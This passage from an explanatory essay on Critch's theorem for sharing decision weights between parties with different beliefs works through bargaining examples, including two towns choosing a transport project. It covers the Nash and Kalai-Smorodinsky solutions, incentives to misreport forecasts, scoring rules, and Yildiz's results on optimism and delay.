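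This is a good argument for letting influence move between the sisters, who want the same thing and lose nothing when the better forecast prevails. It is much weaker for Ines and Karl. Unlike a hypothesis in somebody's head, Karl suffers when the evidence goes against him, because he loses his workshop.

### Deals that only a bet can save

Critch defends the bet by arguing that some agreements would fail without it. This defence depends on whether an alternative could also hold the agreement together. When a buyer's offer made a sale worth 7 to Ines and 3 to Karl, the guesthouse-or-workshop rule could keep them together, but so could a lottery with a 40% chance of the guesthouse and a 60% chance of the mixed building. The lottery is worth 7.6 to her and 3.6 to him, whatever they believe about the ground.

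Now suppose the sale is worth 7 to Ines and 5 to Karl. Any lottery that gives her at least 7 leaves him with 4.5 or less, so only the bet, from which Ines expects 8 and Karl expects 7, can prevent a sale. But under any shared forecast, the bet is worth 10 in total and the sale is worth 12, so at least one of them would be better off selling and agrees to the bet by mistake.

Critch gave Filan the example of agreeing to appear on a podcast because he wrongly trusts the recording software with his privacy. His false belief makes him cooperate, and he later suffers for it. If he had known better, he might have stayed at home, and he allowed that this might have been the right outcome. He worries more about cases in which the alternative to cooperating is war, or companies fighting over incompatible standards. This distinction seems right. Nobody else suffers if two partners sell a plot, but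 a war harms many people who had no part in the negotiations, and preventing one could justify a bet that one side will regret.

For this reason Critch described his theorem as partly a negative result. It shows a conflict between cooperation, which is easier to get if parties can bet on their beliefs, and fairness to those whose beliefs turn out wrong. He thought the process it describes could lead to many bad outcomes. In particular, someone might simply run the formula, so that people sign up to a plan that looks excellent to all of them and some end up "really screwed over". He wanted to add fairness as a constraint, but said he didn't yet know the right balance.

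### A guaranteed minimum

One possible constraint is a minimum level of influence for each party. The loss it causes is easiest to see with money. Suppose Alice and Bob again have €100 to share and logarithmic utility, and Alice gives red a 90% chance while Bob gives it 10%. Their shares of the money then match their influence.

| Guaranteed minimum | Winner and loser get | Sure sum each would accept instead, by their own forecast | The same if both put red at 50% |
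|---|---|---|---|
| None | €90 and €10 | €72 | €30 |
| 20% | €80 and €20 | €70 | €40 |
| 30% | €70 and €30 | €64 | €46 |
| 50% | €50 and €50 | €50 | €50 |

A modest floor of 20% costs each party less than €3 by its own forecast, while someone who thought both colours equally likely would value the protection at about €10. Each further euro of protection costs more as the floor rises, and a floor of 50% eliminates the bet.

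A floor is much less useful with a single cake, because it either gives the loser nothing or turns the bet back into an even split. For decisions like this, it is better to guarantee the loser something definite, such as the jar of cherries, than a percentage.

Over many observations, a floor also keeps a party able to recover. If the true chance changed from 0.6 to 0.5 after 500 observations, the party who believed 0.5 would typically need about 490 more observations to regain equal weight with the party who believed 0.6 without a floor, and about 145 with a floor of 5%. A floor would also have helped the party on the frozen lake that lost all its influence at the first slip.

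This protection disadvantages the accurate party for as long as the agreement lasts, so that party may reasonably ask why it should accept it. One reason is that neither party knows, when they sign, which of them will need the protection.

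## Drafting the agreement

Suppose two towns, Ashton and Burwell, want an agreement of this kind and hire someone to draft it. They have a joint grant for one transport project. Plan A is a tram line that mostly serves Ashton, plan B is a bridge that mostly serves Burwell, and the compromise is a bus route between the towns. A pilot of a shared ticket will finish before they have to choose. Its result won't change what any project is worth to either town, but the towns disagree about how likely the pilot is to succeed.

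| | Ashton | Burwell |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 |
| Plan B | 2 | 10 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |
| No agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the pilot succeeds | 80% | 40% |

If the towns can't agree, the county will pick plan A or plan B. Both towns think the county is equally likely to pick either plan. That would be worth 6 points on average, but each town expects to lose a point to fees and delay.

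### Getting the numbers

The towns should exchange evidence before they exchange offers. If Burwell has already tried a similar ticket, Ashton needs to see the data before it stakes anything on its 80% forecast. Both towns will also find it easier to be candid at this stage, because neither yet knows what a given forecast will earn it. Suppose they have shared all their evidence and still hold to 80% and 40%.

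Each council then writes down its forecast and, separately, how much it values each project, so that nobody mistakes a strong wish for a confident prediction. The drafter can check these values with gambles like the one used to set Ines's value of 6 for the mixed building. Here, a town that values the compromise at 7 should be indifferent between the compromise and a gamble with a 62.5% chance of its own plan and a 37.5% chance of the other town's.

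With equal starting weights, Ashton's weight would be 0.67 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. The tipping points are 0.375 and 0.625, so the towns would carry out plan A after a success and plan B after a failure. Ashton expects 8.4 from this contract and Burwell expects 6.8. Both towns expect more than they would get without an agreement, but Burwell would rather have the plain compromise, which is worth 7, and it has no obvious reason to accept equal weights.

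### Choosing the starting weights

Equal weights on agreed scales are the simplest choice, but they ignore what each town could get without an agreement. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes this objection to any method that only puts everyone's utilities on a common scale and adds them up. He is writing about cooperation between agents who can't communicate, but the objection applies generally. If Burwell could get 6.9 on its own, it would reject an agreement based on equal weights, which would give it less, even though a different agreement could have benefited both towns.

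The usual remedy comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. The Nash bargaining solution is the achievable outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

$$(V_1-d_1)(V_2-d_2)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are what the parties expect from the contract, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they expect without one. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other available contract would be better for one party without being worse for the other, parties in identical positions get the same result, the outcome doesn't depend on the units of either party's utility scale, and removing options that would not have been chosen anyway doesn't change the outcome. At the solution, any change would reduce one party's gain by a larger percentage than it would increase the other's.

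| Contract | Ashton expects | Burwell expects | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A if the pilot succeeds, compromise if it fails | 9.4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Plan A if it succeeds, plan B if it fails | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Compromise either way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Compromise if it succeeds, plan B if it fails | 6.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| A 74% chance of plan A, otherwise the compromise, if it succeeds; plan B if it fails | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

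Suppose that after a success the towns adopt plan A with probability $t$ and the compromise with probability $1-t$, and that after a failure they always adopt plan B. Ashton then expects $6+2.4t$ and Burwell expects $8.8-2t$. The best contract maximizes the product of their gains, $(1+2.4t)(3.8-2t)$, which is largest when $t$ is about 0.74. Both towns prefer this contract to the compromise, and they would lose almost nothing by rounding $t$ to three in four.

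At the Nash solution, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. Ashton gains 2.78 and Burwell gains 2.32, so their starting weights are about 0.455 and 0.545. Unlike Karl, neither town could get its way by changing units, because that would change the weights but not the contract.

Nash's conditions are reasonable, but others are possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. Those maximum gains are 4.4 for Ashton and 4.1 for Burwell, so the rule sets the chance of plan A at about 68%, and Ashton expects 7.6 and Burwell 7.4. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution may be a natural point for people to converge on. In this case the two rules give such similar results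 that the towns have little reason to argue over which to use.

They have more reason to argue about the disagreement point. Suppose Ashton threatens to contest the county's decision in court, which would take one more point from Ashton and two from Burwell. If the drafter accepts 4 and 3 as the disagreement point, the Nash solution moves to plan A after every success, and Ashton gains 0.6 from a threat it never carries out. Treutlein shows that when parties choose their threats this way, one of them can end up worse off than if everyone had looked after their own interests. A drafter would do better to ask what the towns would actually do if the talks failed.

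### The gaps in Critch's theorem

Critch lists six problems that his theorem leaves open, and the towns run into most of them. Ines and Karl had already met two. The first is that the weights take no account of the disagreement point, a problem the Nash solution fixes. The second is that the weights don't determine a plan at a tipping point. With a starting weight of exactly 5/11, Ashton's weight after a success is 0.625, which is a tipping point, so the weights permit any chance of plan A from 0 to 100%, and Burwell's expectation could be anywhere from 6.8 to 8.8. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give the same starting weights here and differ only in the odds of the lottery.

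Critch suggests adjusting the parties' utilities very slightly, so that the set of achievable utilities has a curved edge and each pair of weights corresponds to a single point on it. This would suit a machine, but two councils would find it easier to write "three in four" into the contract.

Critch also leaves open how parties should trade information. Suppose Burwell has withheld results from an earlier trial that would lower Ashton's forecast to 40%. By that forecast, the contract is worth only 4.9 to Ashton, less than no agreement. Ashton could offer some of its weight in return for the results. Burwell expects 7.3 from the existing contract, so it needs at least that much to cooperate. An 11% chance of plan B, with the compromise otherwise, would be enough. This corresponds to cutting Ashton's starting weight from 0.455 to 0.375, and by the better forecast Ashton would expect 6.5 instead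 of 4.9. However, Ashton has to decide how much weight to offer before it knows what the results are worth, and Burwell's offer to trade them already gives Ashton a hint about what they show.

Critch also considers asking each party how its forecast would depend on the other's, then looking for a stable pair of forecasts, which neither party would revise further. Suppose Ashton would settle halfway between 80% and Burwell's final figure, and Burwell would move a quarter of the way from 40% to Ashton's. The stable pair would be about 63% for Ashton and 46% for Burwell. That disagreement is too small to support a bet, and the Nash solution would be the compromise whatever the pilot showed. The method fails when several pairs are stable. In the extreme case, if each town promised to adopt the other's forecast, any shared figure would be stable.

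Critch would also like a machine to learn what people believe and want, since people find it hard to write down their own utility functions. He thinks the hardest problem is that someone might be able to extort concessions from a machine that others can copy or simulate. Two town councils need not worry about either problem, but they should worry about his remaining one, honesty.

### When a false forecast pays

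In the cake example, an honest Alice and an honest Bob each expect 27. Suppose the robot still gives them equal starting weights, but Alice says that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, and she gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, which is just enough for her to get half the cake. Under her real forecast, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18.

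Alice doesn't have to choose her lie carefully, since any figure between 20% and 55% would work. An honest 90% gives her far more influence after a red cake than she needs, so she can give some of it up there to keep more after a green one. Bob has the same temptation:

| | Bob gives his real forecast | Bob says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives her real forecast | 27 and 27 | 18 and 29 |
| Alice says 50% | 29 and 18 | 20 and 20 |

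Each party does better by lying, whatever the other does, but if both lie, they lose the bet and get an even split. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

The Nash solution doesn't prevent such lies. If Burwell claims a 55% chance of success instead of its real forecast of 40%, the calculation reduces the chance of plan A after a success from 74% to 40%. Burwell's expectation, by its real forecast, then rises from 7.3 to 8.0, and Ashton's falls from 7.8 to 7.0.

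A party can also lie about its alternative, and Critch expects parties to exaggerate theirs to get a higher weight. If Burwell persuades the drafter that it could get 6.9 without an agreement, it will expect 8.3 from the contract. If both towns claim 7.6, no contract can satisfy both, and they may end up with 5 each after turning down offers worth more than 7.

### Rewarding honesty

One remedy is to fine parties for inaccurate forecasts using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a party minimizes its expected fine by stating its real belief. Under the quadratic rule, the fine is proportional to the square of the error. If Alice states a probability $p$ that the cake is red, she pays $k(1-p)^2$ if it is red and $kp^2$ if it is green. Her real belief is 90%, so stating $p$ instead raises her expected fine by $k(p-0.9)^2$.

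The fine has to outweigh what Alice can gain by lying. Of the lies that would gain her anything, reporting just under 55% adds the least to her expected fine. It adds about $0.12k$ and gains her 2 points of cake, so $k$ must be more than about 16. If she is honest and the cake turns out green, she would then pay at least 13 points and get no cake. Alice and Bob could receive each other's fines, but they would then be making a second, larger bet, in money. The rule also assumes that money is worth the same to her whichever colour the cake turns out to be, and it can't test what she says about her utilities or her alternative.

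If the parties can pay each other, a side bet may make the forecasts unnecessary. Like Ines and Karl, the towns could choose the compromise and bet money on the result. Burwell could sell Ashton a ticket for €60 that pays €100 if the project succeeds, and both would gladly trade. Neither town has to declare a probability, and declaring a false one wouldn't change the project. They may still bluff about the price, since Ashton would pay up to €80 and Burwell would accept as little as €40.

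This problem has no complete solution when the parties' valuations are private. Critch cites a 1983 paper by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that if either might value it more, a rule that makes honesty worthwhile, leaves both free to refuse, and needs no outside subsidy cannot ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. If both valuations are spread evenly between €0 and €100, the best such rule allows a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least €25 higher, which loses about 16% of the possible gain.

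Towns with private alternatives are in a similar position, so some worthwhile contracts will fail even if the drafter does everything right. Adding parties makes failure more likely. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent. It proves that, under mild conditions, the chance of approving an efficient proposal falls to zero as the number of people grows.

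Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extended the Nash solution to parties with private information by choosing only among rules that make it worthwhile for them to be honest. *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information* (2023) describes a rule under which people's reports and their decision to take part don't depend on their beliefs about each other. Such a rule is attractive for parties who disagree, but it covers how to share a surplus and doesn't elicit an honest forecast of a pilot.

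### Why optimistic parties may refuse to sign

Different beliefs can also disrupt the negotiation itself, if each side expects to be in a stronger position later. Muhamet Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) begins with two people dividing a dollar. The dollar will be worth less tomorrow, say 70 cents, and nothing after that. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take everything, because the other would get nothing by refusing. If each is certain of making that offer, each wants at least 70 cents today. Those demands add up to more than a dollar, so they can't agree until tomorrow.

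Many writers have used this reasoning to explain strikes and lawsuits, but Yildiz showed that it depends on the short deadline. Suppose the same two people have four days, the dollar loses 30% of its value each day, and each person is certain of making every remaining offer.

On the third day, they would wait for the last day. On the second, both know that refusing means a two-day delay, after which the whole dollar would be worth only 49 cents in that day's terms. Whoever makes the offer therefore gives the other 49 cents and keeps 51. On the first day, the prospect of 51 cents tomorrow is worth about 36 cents, so two people who are each certain of making the next day's offer can agree at once. Yildiz's theorem generalises the example. If the parties' optimism will last long enough, and they both know it, they agree immediately, because each has little to gain by waiting when the other will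 be just as stubborn tomorrow.

Optimism can still cause delay if it is about to fade. Yildiz measures optimism by adding together the probability each party gives itself of making the next offer, then subtracting 1. He proves that there is no delay if optimism won't drop too fast. If waiting one round reduces the value by 5%, the limit is a drop of about five percentage points per round. A deadline acts like a sudden drop, and Yildiz (2010) explains in *Bargaining with Optimism* that optimistic parties may wait until the last moment even if this shrinks what they are dividing by about half.

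Learning can also delay agreement. Yildiz (2004) showed that if each party expects the evidence to prove it right, each will wait for the other to be persuaded. Parties who hide their beliefs may hold out to gain a reputation for optimism. Ali (2006) found that among three or more parties, even lasting optimism can cause delay, though the delay shrinks as the time between offers gets shorter.

Ashton and Burwell should worry most about optimism over the county's decision. Each puts its chances there at 50%. If each put its own chance above 75%, it would expect more than 7 from the county and would refuse the plain compromise. A bet on the pilot could still satisfy both up to about 82%, but above that no contract based on the pilot could. Similarly, in a lawsuit where the court may award 100 and a trial would cost each side 10, risk-neutral parties can't settle if the plaintiff's estimate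 of its chance of winning is more than 20 points above the defendant's estimate of that same chance.

Their disagreement about the pilot, by contrast, is no reason to wait. *Bargaining Over Risky Assets* (Yildiz, 2002) describes two investors who are each certain that tomorrow's news will favour them. If they can trade only shares in their assets, they put off trading and expect utilities of 4 and about 4.2. A contract that gave everything to whoever the news favoured would be worth 4.5 to each, and they would sign it immediately. Yildiz proves that when parties can bet on every event they disagree about, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium. The towns can write into a contract today whatever they expect to negotiate after the pilot. If they wait for the result, they will have nothing left to bet on and the Nash solution will be the compromise, so each will give up part of what it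 now expects.

### Saying what counts as success

The contract's terms can depend only on what someone reports about the pilot, so they should use a condition that is easy to check, such as "at least 5,000 people use the ticket in June, by the operator's count", rather than "the ticket proves popular", which would invite a dispute. Ashton expects 9.2 after a success and gets 2 after a failure, while Burwell expects 3.3 after a success and 10 after a failure. Ashton might therefore find it worthwhile to buy a few hundred tickets for its staff, and Burwell might find it worthwhile to discourage people from buying them, so the count should be one that neither town can easily influence.

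Errors in the count hurt both towns, even if they are equally likely in either direction. If the operator reports the wrong result 10% of the time, Ashton's forecast of a reported success falls to 74% and Burwell's rises to 42%. The towns disagree less about the report than about the pilot, so the best contract is worth 7.3 to Ashton instead of 7.8, and 7.2 to Burwell instead of 7.3.

The towns also need a rule for a pilot that ends early. If both gave an early end the same probability, Ashton's weight would stay at 0.455 and they would adopt the compromise. But if early figures pointed to failure, Ashton would gain 5 points by getting the pilot cancelled. A rule that extended the pilot by a month would be safer.

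Courts offer a model for such terms. In a high-low contract, which Yildiz describes in his 2010 paper, the two sides of a lawsuit agree on a high payment if the defendant loses and a low one if the defendant wins, then go to trial. This keeps their bet on the verdict but limits its size. The same paper reports Andreoni and Madoff's finding that parties settle more often if a judge can award part of the claim than if the winner takes everything, because the awards they expect are closer together. The towns could likewise raise the chance of plan A gradually with the number of passengers. A miscount of ten people would then hardly matter, but the towns would gain less from the contract, because it would make less use of their disagreement.

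For results the towns can foresee, the contract should name the projects rather than the weights. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets explicit could help parties write more attractive contracts. Explicit bets would also let both councils see what they stand to lose. The weights are still useful for decisions nobody foresaw, such as where to put the ticket office.

### Signs of a bad draft

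If Ashton's mayor is surprised to learn that the contract calls for the bridge when the pilot fails, the town isn't ready to sign. The bridge is worth 2 points to Ashton, less than it expects from the county, so the town will look for a way out at that point. The contract needs some means of enforcement to prevent this.

A draft is fragile if a small change in a forecast would make a party regret it. Ashton should prefer this contract to the plain compromise only if it thinks the chance of success is above 69%, and Burwell only if it thinks the chance is below 45%. Ashton has some room for error, but Burwell, whose forecast is 40%, has very little. Both councils should know that the contract is purely a bet compared with the compromise, because no single forecast satisfies both conditions.

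Rounding a starting weight can change which plan is chosen. Rounding Ashton's from 0.4545 to 0.46 raises its weight after a success to 0.63 and makes plan A certain, while rounding it to 0.45 makes the compromise certain. The difference between these outcomes is worth 2 points to Burwell, though hardly anyone reading the contract would notice the rounding.

The drafter should also pause at a forecast of 0% or 100%, because one party on the frozen lake lost all its influence by being that certain. The drafter should do the same if a forecast changes after the parties have seen the formula. If Burwell raises its estimate from 40% to 55% without new evidence about the ticket, it is probably responding to the formula.
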